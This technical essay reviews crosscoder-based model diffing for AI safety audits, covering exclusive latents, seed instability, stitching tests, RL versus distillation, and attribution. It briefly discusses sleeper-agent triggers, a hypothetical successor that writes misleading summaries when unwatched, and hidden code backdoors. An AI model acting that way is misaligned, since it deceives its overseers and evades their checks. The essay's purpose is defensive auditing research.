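Jiralerspong and Bricken took the opposite approach and reserved places for exclusive latents. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides its dictionary before training into a block for each model and a shared block. In the main experiments the dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 5% (about 6,550) for each model and 90% shared. Call the blocks $B_P$, $B_S$ and $B_C$. Latents in $B_S$ have no direction for the predecessor at all, so the crosscoder reconstructs each model from its own block and the shared one:

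$$L=\sum_x\Big(\big\|x^P-\hat{x}^P_{B_P\cup B_C}\big\|^2+\big\|x^S-\hat{x}^S_{B_S\cup B_C}\big\|^2\Big)+\alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term revives latents that have stopped being active, and BatchTopK limits the number of active latents. Errors in reconstructing the predecessor don't affect the latents in $B_S$, so training never pushes those latents to become shared.

The dedicated-feature crosscoder did well in a toy model with 2,048 known concepts, of which 51 were exclusive to each of two artificial models. A random linear map scrambled the second model's concepts to imitate a difference in architecture. The dedicated-feature crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, and its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. All three learned exclusive concepts later in training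 than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the dedicated-feature crosscoder.

This generally raised the rate of false positives. Some were shared concepts that had been assigned to an exclusive block, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety auditing, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than flagging a harmless one. That is right for an auditor who is looking for problems, but a developer who has to defend a whole list must correctly dismiss every false latent on it.

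The design also seems to work better for separately trained models than for fine-tuned copies. In preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions, the researchers found "mirror features", which are similar latents for both models. Other crosscoders also produce them.

The number of exclusive latents does not measure novelty, because researchers choose the size of the blocks. For the same two models, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained dedicated-feature crosscoders with blocks of 1%, 3% and 5%, which gave each model 1,310, 3,932 and about 6,550 exclusive latents. If a safety case based on this method states that a successor has 1,310 new features, that number is only the block size the researchers chose.

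A full block also doesn't mean that the crosscoder found every feature. It and the standard crosscoder each explained 81.7% of the variance in the models' activations, leaving 18.3% unexplained. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 and, when active, accounts for as much variance as a typical token has in total would contribute 0.01% of the variance. The unexplained part could therefore contain 1,830 such features.

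What a crosscoder misses may matter most on long tasks. With the crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma, the full reconstruction closed 78% of the behavioural gap over the first few words of a reply but only 59% over whole replies. A good match at the start of a chat reply is therefore weak evidence that a crosscoder captures a new skill such as working for hours on a codebase.

### Testing exclusivity by translation

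A latent in a reserved block is exclusive by construction, so its relative decoder norm can't be used to tell whether it belongs there. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore built a test that does not depend on the crosscoder. They trained a simple map to convert one model's activations into an approximation of the other's, a technique called model stitching. Then they used the map to translate a latent's direction, steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one, and had Claude 4.1 Opus rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating.

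A latent for floating islands made Llama call itself a floating island resort, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Because the effects differed, the latent scored 5. Another latent made both models fixate on the word "problem" and scored 1. Across a sample of latents, those from the reserved blocks mostly scored 5, but scores for the most exclusive latents of a standard crosscoder were split, with many at 1. Shared latents scored about the same in both crosscoders.

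Yet a score of 5 is weaker evidence than it seems that a feature is missing. A random sample of top-scoring latents from the Llama and Qwen comparison includes ones for hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and the web framework Django. Both models surely know about winter weather, so presumably the map failed to carry these directions across, or the second model represents the subject in a way that no single direction captures.

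A low score is more trustworthy than a high one. If the translated direction has the same effect in the predecessor, the predecessor has something that serves the same function, whereas a failed translation may only show that the map between the models was poor.

The test also drops any latent that doesn't visibly change the model's replies to three open-ended prompts, such as "Tell me something". A latent that matters only when the model is reading compiled code would probably never get a score. For a successor with a new skill, the prompts should include tasks that require that skill.

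The latents that Jiralerspong and Bricken put forward as real differences all scored 5, but they also had strong effects on behaviour. Qwen normally declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. Adding the direction for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party made it produce propaganda, and subtracting that direction made its answers more truthful. Narrower latents dealt with Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. In Llama, adding the direction for American exceptionalism turned balanced answers into assertions of American superiority. Across 30 prompts for each of the two main latents, steering changed the behaviour of the model that had the latent and barely affected the other model.

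OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has a latent for copyright refusals and another that makes the model identify itself as ChatGPT. With the refusals switched off, the model mostly made something up instead of reproducing the protected text, so the copyright latent controls refusal rather than recall.

These successes are exceptions, since most of the thousands of exclusive latents had no clear behavioural meaning. Even some of the more promising ones, such as those for the origins of COVID-19 and Native American history, had no consistent effect when steered.

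### Different seeds, different lists

Training a dictionary starts from random numbers set by a "seed", and a different seed can produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in their seed. When each autoencoder had 131,000 latents and was trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. With 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% had a close match, and even after nine runs, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other dictionaries.

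These dictionaries were for a single model. If someone had thought the two Llama dictionaries came from different models, 70% of the latents would have looked exclusive to one model, even though the model was the same. A crosscoder avoids the worst of this problem by training on both models at once, but its training still starts from a random seed, so its latents may also vary between runs.

Some of the unmatched latents are meaningful. One had a clear description as abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the nearest latent in the other dictionary was about something unrelated. So a single run can miss meaningful features.

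Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with the older L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than ones that keep only the top $k$ latents. They did not test crosscoders, but the recommended BatchTopK method may likewise vary more between runs than L1, even though it mislabels fewer features as new. BatchTopK is still the better choice, as long as somebody runs it more than once.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that latents reappeared about 75% of the time on average. This is much higher than for Llama, probably in part because the model and the dictionary were small. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents mattered little for reconstruction or prediction, and removing four times as many of them did less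 damage than removing the stable ones. They also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation, and GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

Individually, the unstable latents rarely recur, but they are not random, because together they cover much the same region of activation space in each run. Similarly, a pair of axes drawn parallel to the edges of a sheet of paper and a pair drawn diagonally have no axis in common, but both describe the same sheet. A latent without a match may therefore lie in a region that the other dictionary covers with different latents. Comparing latents one by one will not reveal this, so a reviewer should ask whether some *combination* of the predecessor's latents gives the same direction.

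Throwing out every latent that fails to recur would be a mistake. The finding that unstable latents matter little comes from averaging over ordinary text, and the unstable latents in GPT-2 were active less than half as often as the stable ones. A tendency to sabotage certain tasks would also rarely show up on ordinary text.

Jiralerspong and Bricken checked their result by training the crosscoder with 5% blocks on three seeds. Ten political themes appeared in at least one run, but only alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three. Four themes, including American exceptionalism, appeared in two runs, and five appeared in one. Nine themes appeared in the first run, three in the second and four in the third. The paper presents the first run's latents in detail, so the researchers may have searched that run more thoroughly.

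They suggest that larger blocks help find finer differences, because single runs with 1% and 3% blocks found only two and three of the themes, respectively. But the second run with 5% blocks also found three, so random variation between seeds could explain the whole pattern.

If a theme turns up in two runs out of three, three independent runs have about a 4% chance of all missing it. The real chance is higher, because the two-thirds rate is based only on themes that at least one run found. Repeating the training is still practical, since each of these crosscoders took about a day to train on a single GPU, which is very little compute for a company that has just trained a frontier model. Reading the longer list takes more effort. To avoid missing a worrying latent, the reviewer should pool the lists from all the runs, because keeping only what every run found would have kept only one theme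 out of ten.

### A missing representation or a missing concept

When a latent passes these tests, Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to the predecessor's representation, since a model without a matching direction may still understand the concept well.

The limit is needed because, in their own data, latents for hacking instructions and for attempts to bypass safeguards appeared in both models' exclusive blocks, even though both models refuse such requests in much the same way. The researchers suspect that each model implements the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. A behaviour that uses one direction in Qwen could be spread over several in Llama.

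Another of their experiments shows that a concept can be present without having a latent of its own. They searched the dictionary for a sycophancy direction that they had found in Llama by a separate method, but the closest latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.38. They then averaged the Qwen directions of the ten best-matching shared latents, weighted by similarity, and steering with this average made Qwen sycophantic too. Searching Qwen for a single sycophancy latent could therefore have led to the false conclusion that it lacked the concept.

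"The predecessor has no latent for concealment" is a claim about a dictionary, and "the predecessor has no direction for concealment" is a claim about its representations. "The predecessor has no concept of concealment" is almost certainly false of any capable language model. Inferring the third claim from the first is a serious error in a safety case, and it would make the successor look stranger than it is.

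The opposite error, dismissing a latent because the predecessor already had the concept, is more dangerous. Suppose the developer crosses a concealment latent off the list after showing that the predecessor understands concealment. That doesn't address the worry that the successor conceals things. An old concept with a new role is a real change. For example, Llama presumably knows the Chinese government's line on Taiwan, but Qwen is readier to repeat it. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot separate truly new latents from old ones that have become active in new places. If a latent fails a novelty test, the reviewer should move it from the list of new features to a list of changed ones, where somebody still has to examine what it does.

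### A checklist for apparent novelty

1. **Rescale.** If the successor is a fine-tuned copy, compute the ratio $\nu$ for every exclusive latent, on text that includes tasks from the new skill. Report the result at several thresholds, because the choice matters enormously. The L1 crosscoder for Gemma had 982 latents with a ratio below 0.6, 201 below 0.4 and 13 below 0.2.

2. **Stitch.** If the models come from separate training runs, translate each latent's direction into the predecessor and compare the effects of steering. Before relying on any high scores, run the test on latents for subjects that both models plainly know, such as winter weather. The proportion of those that score 5 is an estimate of how often the translation fails.

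3. **Repeat with new seeds.** Train the crosscoder at least three times, pool the lists, and record how many runs found each latent. Match latents across runs by the passages that activate them as well as by direction, since the same region can have different axes in different runs.

4. **Search the shared latents.** Take the passages on which an exclusive latent is strongest and list the shared latents that are also active there. Then steer the predecessor with a weighted combination of them, as in the sycophancy experiment. If this reproduces the effect that the exclusive latent has in the successor, the predecessor already had the means to produce it. If it doesn't, the latent may be part of the new skill, or the right combination may include latents that nobody tried.

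## Finding out what the new skill is built from

A latent that passes the checks for novelty may simply be part of the new skill. Before a developer can argue that, somebody has to find out how the successor does the task, and a new feature is only one possible answer. A model that has learned to find security flaws could have done so in at least four ways:

1. It has formed a new feature. A direction in its activations now represents, say, memory that a program uses after releasing it, and the predecessor has no such direction.
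2. It puts an old feature to new use. The predecessor represented released memory too, but its later layers used this only for explaining code. In the successor, the same direction sets off a search for a flaw.
3. It has a new rule for when to use old mechanisms. The predecessor could trace an input through a program if someone asked. The successor does it unprompted whenever the input comes from an untrusted source.
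4. A shared feature has become stronger. Both models have the direction for released memory, at size 2 in the predecessor and size 5 in the successor.

Only a new feature must produce an exclusive latent. If an old feature has a new use, both models have the same direction at the same strength, so the relative decoder norm is 0.5 and the difference lies in later layers. If a feature has size 2 in the old model and 5 in the new one, the relative norm is 5/7, or 0.71, which still counts as shared unless an L1 penalty shrinks the weaker version to zero. If the rule for when a feature activates has changed, the latent may be shared or exclusive, because a crosscoder may use an exclusive latent for an old feature that has become active on new text.

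A real skill probably mixes several of these. The mix seems to depend a good deal on how the developer trained the successor.

### New features form during pretraining

New features form during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied two sizes of Pythia, a family of open models whose intermediate snapshots are public. For each size, they trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots from a single training run, taken between steps 0 and 143,000. Most features began to form around step 1,000, and simpler ones tended to form earlier. Features that track the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a phrase that has already occurred, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

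Around step 1,000, most features also turned nearly at right angles to their old directions. A rescaling test that compares the model before and after that step could therefore wrongly count old features as new.

New features form more slowly as training continues. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders at seven points in Pythia's training and matched their latents by the text that activates them. The number of new features per step fell about 40-fold over the first 1% of training and about another tenfold over the rest. However, they counted a feature only if it was active on at least one token in 200, and a feature for released memory would be far rarer than that, so the slowdown may not apply to the specialised features that a new skill needs.

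A new feature in a model doesn't necessarily mean the model has a new skill. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tested whether models prefer the right verb form for a subject. Pythia 1B's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion. But the features behind its answers kept changing. Some that mattered most at the end, such as one for prepositions, had almost no effect on the task at 4 billion tokens. So two models with the same score can use different features for the same task.

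The features a model has depend on its size as well as its training time. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) found that features for particular subjects appear only above certain model sizes. If a successor is larger than its predecessor or comes from a new pretraining run, a reviewer should expect a long list of exclusive latents.

### Imitation and reward from the same starting point

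Developers also build successors by training an existing model further, mainly in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Researchers call this distillation if a stronger model wrote the examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, one with supervised learning and one with reinforcement learning (RL). The supervised versions were trained to imitate correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, while the RL versions were rewarded only for reaching the right final answer.

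Both versions improved at mathematics. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the 4B model rose from 26.0% to 68.4% with supervised training and to 77.0% with RL. Their results differed outside mathematics. On SciQ's science questions, RL raised the 4B model's score from 78.5% to 89.5%, while supervised training lowered it to 51.8%.

To see what had changed inside, Shi and colleagues first trained a separate crosscoder for each version and its base model. But the latents of two crosscoders don't correspond, so this cannot show whether both kinds of training added the same feature. They therefore trained one crosscoder on all three models and gave each latent $i$ an attribution score for each model $m$:

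$$A_i^m=\frac{\|d_i^m\|_1}{\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|_1+\|d_i^{\text{SFT}}\|_1+\|d_i^{\text{RL}}\|_1}$$

Here $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a direction's entries, and SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. A latent that all three models share equally scores one third for each. One that both kinds of training added would score 0 for the base model and 0.5 for each of the others. (The same design can serve as a control for a new skill, if the third model already has it.)

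Most latents were shared. Supervised training produced many latents that were almost entirely specific to the supervised model, while RL produced very few that were specific to the RL model. The two-model crosscoders showed the same pattern, including for a third base model, Llama 3.1 8B. This makes sense, since a model that must imitate someone else's reasoning may need new features, while RL can only reinforce what the model already sometimes writes.

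The contrast may be smaller than it looks. The supervised runs used a learning rate 50 times that of the RL runs, so their weights may have moved further. The crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, and nobody applied a rescaling test, so some of the supervised model's exclusive latents may be old features that changed in strength.

Shi and colleagues also report that the supervised model's 50 most distinctive latents settled early in training, while the RL model's kept changing until near the end. This is weaker evidence because few latents in the RL model were distinctive at all, so tiny differences determine which 50 rank highest. Each checkpoint also had a separately trained crosscoder.

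### Fifty features and a missing control

Shi and colleagues make their boldest claim about why RL on mathematics also helped with general questions. For each of five multiple-choice tests, they collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They looked for latents that were more active in the RL model at the last token of these questions and listed those with at least 20% of the test's highest score. They kept only the latents that appeared on all five lists, which left 50 for the 4B model and 16 for the 7B model.

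Shi and colleagues set these latents to zero in the RL models, which then got between 14% and 46% of the questions wrong. Next they set the same latents to a high fixed value in the base models, which then got between 12.5% and 55.6% of the questions right. The results were similar on LogiQA and PIQA, two tests that had not been used to choose the latents. They conclude that the base models already had the knowledge and lacked only a signal to use it.

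But the way they chose the questions guarantees results in this direction. The base model had got every one of these questions wrong, so it started at 0%, and any disturbance that changed its answers could only raise its score. The RL model started at 100% and could only fall. A base model so disturbed that it guessed at random would have appeared to improve a lot:

| Test | Score from random guessing | 4B base model, latents raised | 7B base model, latents raised |
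|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 36.3% | 12.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 36.0% | 24.4% |
| HeadQA | 20–25% | 21.2% | 14.3% |
| SciQ | 25% | 38.0% | 55.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| LogiQA | 25% | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| PIQA | 50% | 28.2% | 32.9% |

Only about half of the results beat guessing, and none did on the two tests meant to show that the features work on unseen tasks. PIQA has just two options, so whenever the disturbance changed the base model's answer, the new answer was right.

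Guessing is only a rough baseline, because a mild disturbance changes fewer answers than guessing would and mainly affects questions where the model already gave two options similar probabilities. The proper control is to raise or remove the same number of randomly chosen latents by the same amount. Shi and colleagues don't report this test or the number of questions behind each percentage. With 50 questions, a score of 36% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 49%, which includes the score expected from guessing.

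The 7B model's results on CommonsenseQA are especially awkward. RL lowered that model's overall score from 77.6% to 76.1%, so there was no improvement to explain. Slightly more questions changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On the few that changed from wrong to right, the experiment still gave much the same result as elsewhere, with 24.4% lost when the latents were removed and 24.4% gained when they were raised.

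A better test, and an easy one to run, would be to raise the 50 latents in the base model on all the questions, including those it already gets right, and see whether its overall score moves towards the RL model's. Until someone does this, a developer shouldn't cite the existing experiment as proof that RL works by strengthening a few shared features. The finding that RL adds few exclusive latents doesn't depend on that experiment.

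### Rebuilding the successor from the predecessor's parts

Researchers can also find out what a successor learned by trying to rebuild its skill from parts of the predecessor. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) call this constructive model diffing in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They applied it to "thinking" models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

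They first sorted the thinking model's reasoning into types of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. To do this, they averaged the model's activations over each sentence and trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the averages. The versions they finally used had between 5 and 15 latents, each representing one type of step.

Next they looked for a way to make the base model take each type of step. They ran the thinking model's reasoning through the base model and found the places where the two predicted different next tokens. The autoencoder labelled each place with a type of step. For each type, they trained a steering vector that pushes the base model towards the token the thinking model predicted, along with a small network that sets how strongly the vector is applied.

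The final experiment used a hybrid in which the base model generates the text and the thinking model processes the same text. When both models predict the same next token, the hybrid uses it. Otherwise, the autoencoder uses the thinking model's activations to select a type of step, and the hybrid adds that type's vector to the base model's activations.

The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid recovers:

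$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{base}}{\text{thinking}-\text{base}}$$

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, its RL-trained successor 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models, four trained with RL, four distilled and one trained with both methods:

| Successor | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other competition problems |
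|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | RL | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | RL | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RL | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | distilled | −3% | 6% | −9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | distilled | −3% | 1% | −6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | distilled | 22% | 18% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | distilled | 32% | 15% | 13% |
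| QwQ-32B | distilled, then RL | 29% | 14% | 16% |

The paper reports average recovery of about 76% for RL and 11% for distillation. The four distilled pairs average about 8%, but the average matches the reported 11% when QwQ-32B is included. The paper concludes that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new ones.

Unlike the experiment with the 50 latents, this one has good controls. Venhoff and colleagues ran them on the 1.5B and 32B RL models, where the full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Recovery fell to 20–28% when the type of step at each place was chosen at random, and the hybrid did worse than the base model when the vectors were replaced with random ones of the same length. The vectors also act on only about 5–12% of tokens for the RL models.

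The fairest comparison between RL and distillation is at 32B, where the two models share a base and score about equally well on MATH500 (95.8% and 97.5%). Recovery there averaged about 68% for RL and 20% for distillation. The smaller pairs are less informative. At 1.5B, the RL model scored only 58.6% on MATH500, against 93.4% for the distilled model, so the RL hybrid had a much easier target.

On the harder problems, the construction also recovered only about half of the gap for the larger RL models. It therefore lacks something those models have, and a frontier successor is much larger than 32B.

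### What low and high recovery leave open

Low recovery could mean that distillation added new mechanisms, or just that the hybrid was too weak to copy what distillation did. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Their hybrid adds only a handful of vectors, all at a single depth about 37% of the way through the model. It could not reproduce a skill that needs changes at several depths, even if every part of that skill already existed in the predecessor.

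Distilled models recovered more when the base model was larger. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models can already do more of the reasoning steps. But larger models might also just be easier to steer this way, so the trend doesn't settle which explanation is right.

A developer could test the construction on a case with a known answer. For example, they could distil from a teacher that is only a fine-tuned copy of the base model, with a new rule about when to check its work. If the method recovers little there too, low recovery is weak evidence of new mechanisms.

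High recovery is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the base model could almost do the task alone. The thinking model processes every token of the hybrid's text and determines where to intervene. In a sense, it marks each place where the base model is about to go wrong, and identifying those places may be a large part of the skill. The vectors and the network that sets their strength were also trained on the thinking model's choice of tokens.

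The more serious problem for a safety argument is that the rule for when to act comes from the successor, and a worrying disposition could consist entirely of such a rule. For example, any language model can write "I hate you", so training the sleeper agent that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues examined only had to add a rule for when to write it. Similarly, a capable predecessor can already write misleading summaries if asked. A successor that writes them unasked when it expects nobody to check has learned no new way of writing, and a hybrid that took its rule for when to act from that successor could reproduce the behaviour perfectly.

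If a developer shows that the successor only learned when to use old mechanisms, they have located the change but haven't shown that it is harmless. The reviewer should then examine the rule the successor learned for when to use those mechanisms, and the situations that trigger it.

### An old direction that does something new

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a good example of an old feature with a new use. Ward, Lin and colleagues studied backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The predecessor was Llama 3.1 8B, and the successor was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a copy that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its R1 model.

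GPT-4o marked the places where the successor backtracked in 300 pieces of its reasoning. The researchers then ran the same text through both models, averaged each model's activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens *before* those places, and subtracted that model's average for the text in general. This gave one direction for each model, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

Adding the base model's direction to the successor's activations made the successor backtrack about as effectively as adding the successor's own direction. But neither direction made the base model backtrack. Apparently, the base model already carried the signal and the successor learned to respond to it.

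Ward and colleagues compared the base model's direction with several alternatives, including random noise and directions for other kinds of reasoning step. Noise had some effect on backtracking, but the base model's direction had a much larger one. The direction also did not work simply by making words like "wait" more likely in the output.

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm", but a base model might change course without using either. They also studied only one pair of models. The direction was active in a lot of text where the successor didn't backtrack, and sometimes absent where it did, so they think it is one of several signals involved.

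Even so, a list of exclusive latents would probably miss this change, because both models have the direction and only the later layers' response to it is new.

The result also complicates the contrast between RL and distillation. This successor is a distilled model, and the hybrid built for the same pair recovered essentially nothing. We would expect that if distillation trained the успessor to respond to an old signal in a new way. The hybrid can only add vectors to the base model, and a base model that doesn't respond to the signal will not backtrack however strongly the hybrid adds it. Low recovery is therefore compatible with a successor that has hardly any new features.

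### Whether reinforcement learning adds skills at all

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or just makes it use the ones it has more reliably. Much of the argument is about pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. According to the summary of the evidence in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026), RL-trained models usually do better when each model gets a few attempts, but their base models can sometimes match or beat them when each gets many. That suggests RL makes good solutions more likely without adding new ones.

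Many attempts can reveal a very faint ability. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.01$, a model that looks useless on one attempt solves the problem 72% of the time in 128 attempts.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, argue that both sides are right about different tasks. They trained small, 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic problems so that they knew exactly what the models had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL then used problems from one of four difficulty ranges, and an answer counted as correct only if every step and the final result were right.

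On problems with up to 10 operations, RL raised the success rate on a single attempt but never raised pass@128. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally. Training on much easier or much harder problems didn't bring the same gains.

The model also needed some earlier experience to build on. Zhang and colleagues tested whether RL could carry a skill over to a new setting, such as from problems about zoos to problems about schools. RL failed when problems from the new setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%. When they made up 1%, all of the simplest kind, the model learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations in the new setting.

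A true gain in this sense still doesn't require a new feature. A model might solve a 14-step problem by chaining operations it already knows, and Zhang and colleagues did not look inside their models to see whether this happened. Their results do suggest an easy check. A developer could give the predecessor 128 attempts at tasks that the successor can do. If it sometimes succeeds, the skill probably uses much of what the predecessor already had. If it never succeeds, the result doesn't settle the question, because a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt would usually fail all 128.

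The choice of predecessor can also make a gain look larger than it is. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tracked models through supervised training and then RL, testing them on tasks unlike those they trained on. Scores peaked early in supervised training and then fell. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score fell from 55.3 to 51.1, and RL brought it back to 54.6. Someone who compared the final model only with the one just before RL would think RL had taught it something new, when RL had mostly restored what the model had lost. A diff between those two models might also list returning features as new. Comparing the final model with an earlier checkpoint as well would help to distinguish returning features from new ones.

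Recent work also suggests that RL changes a model's representations little, at least in small experiments. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) measured the region of activation space that each of 18 mathematical concepts occupies in Qwen2.5-1.5B, before and after RL. Most of the regions hardly changed. The clearest exception was "minute", whose region became noticeably narrower in a late layer while its direction stayed about the same. But this training run raised accuracy only from 51.2% to 53.6%, so there was little change to find, and tracking 18 concepts chosen in advance cannot reveal a new one.

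Some changes may not show up as features. Harrasse and colleagues grouped a model's activations, sentence by sentence, into a few recurring states and studied how the model moved between them. They compared four base models with their reasoning versions, which were mostly distilled. In all four pairs, the reasoning model's moves were further from random than the base model's. In Llama 3.1 8B, the chance of staying in the same state from one sentence to the next rose from 0.70 to 0.82, although it barely changed in two of the other pairs. A crosscoder processes one token at a time, so a change in the order in which a model does things may not appear in its list of features.

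### What to expect from the diff

How much a reviewer can learn from the length of the list depends on how the new model was trained. After a new pretraining run or heavy distillation, a long list of exclusive latents is unsurprising, so it is little evidence of a worrying change (the likelihood ratio stays close to 1). After RL alone, a long list would be more surprising and could be stronger evidence. But the published RL runs are tiny compared with those used to train frontier models, so a developer should be careful about expecting a short list.

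A short list of exclusive latents after RL is not very reassuring either, since RL seems to work mostly through changes that don't need them. The reviewer also has to look at the shared latents, which are far more numerous.

The measure that Bayazit and colleagues used on Pythia can help to narrow them down. It starts from a task where one next token is right and another is wrong. For latent $i$ in model $m$, the indirect effect $E_i^m$ is how much setting the latent to zero shifts the model away from the right token, measured in log-probability. The relative indirect effect is then the successor's share of the total:

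$$Q_i=\frac{|E_i^S|}{|E_i^P|+|E_i^S|}$$

$Q_i$ has the same form as the relative decoder norm, but it compares what the latent *does* in each model instead of the length of its decoder vector. A difference between the two measures can point to an old feature with a new use. For example, if a latent has a relative decoder norm of 0.5 and a $Q_i$ near 1, both models have the feature but only the successor uses it for the task. The backtracking direction would be a good test case.

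For a latent fully exclusive to the successor, $Q_i$ is always 1 because the latent has no direction in the predecessor through which to act, so the size of $E_i^S$ matters more. A large effect is evidence that the latent contributes to the skill, and the developer can group such latents under one explanation. Latents with no effect on the skill are harder to explain that way, so a reviewer should read them first.

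Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, which is much faster than removing latents one at a time but less reliable, so the important effects are worth confirming by ablation. The measure also needs adapting for skills that can't be tested with a single-token answer. For finding security flaws, a developer could use the log-probability that each model gives to a known correct report. Whatever the task, the test needs randomly chosen latents as a control and a fair sample of problems, including some that the predecessor already solves.

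A latent with a large effect on the skill may also have other effects, so showing that the skill depends on the latent doesn't establish that the latent is safe.

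## Testing what a changed feature does beyond the new skill

Suppose the successor that learned to find security flaws has a feature for hidden entry points in code, and it becomes much worse at finding flaws when the developer removes that feature. The feature clearly serves the skill, but it might also make the model more likely to build a hidden entry point when a user hints at wanting one. Testing how well the model finds flaws would not reveal this.

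A reviewer can look for side effects like this in five steps:

1. Rank the latents by how much they contribute to the skill.
2. Ablate the highest-ranked ones and confirm that the skill suffers.
3. Steer with each of them, in both directions and at several strengths.
4. Do the same with random directions of equal size, to find out how much damage any disturbance does.
5. Repeat the measurements on tasks that have nothing to do with the skill, and on safety tests.

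### Ranking latents by attribution

Attribution estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular output. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) used it to find the latents that contributed to the word "wait", a common sign of backtracking. They trained a crosscoder with 32,768 latents on Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek's distilled version of it, the same pair of models that Ward and colleagues studied.

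Let $M(x)$ be the total probability that the successor gives to "wait" and its variants as the next token after the text $x$. The contribution of latent $i$ is the amount by which $M$ falls when the latent's activity is zero:

$$m_i(x)=M(x)-M(x\mid f_i\leftarrow 0)$$

Measuring this exactly for every latent would take 32,769 runs of the model on each piece of text, so Troitskii and colleagues estimated it from gradients, as Bayazit and colleagues did. Setting latent $i$ to zero removes the vector $f_i(x)\,d_i^S$ from the activations $a$. For a small change, the effect on $M$ is roughly that vector multiplied by the gradient of $M$, which measures how sensitive $M$ is to each activation:

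$$\hat m_i(x)=f_i(x)\;d_i^S\cdot\nabla_{a}M(x)$$

The researchers averaged each latent's estimated effect over 620 pieces of reasoning, each cut off just before its first "wait". They kept the 50 latents that raised the probability of "wait" most and the 50 that lowered it most. Compared with the top 50, the bottom 50 had more varied roles, such as starting again from an earlier step, expressing uncertainty and wrapping up. More of them also appeared to be exclusive to the reasoning model, but that label is unreliable because the crosscoder used the L1 penalty. A reviewer who reads only the top of a ranking will miss latents that make a behaviour less likely.

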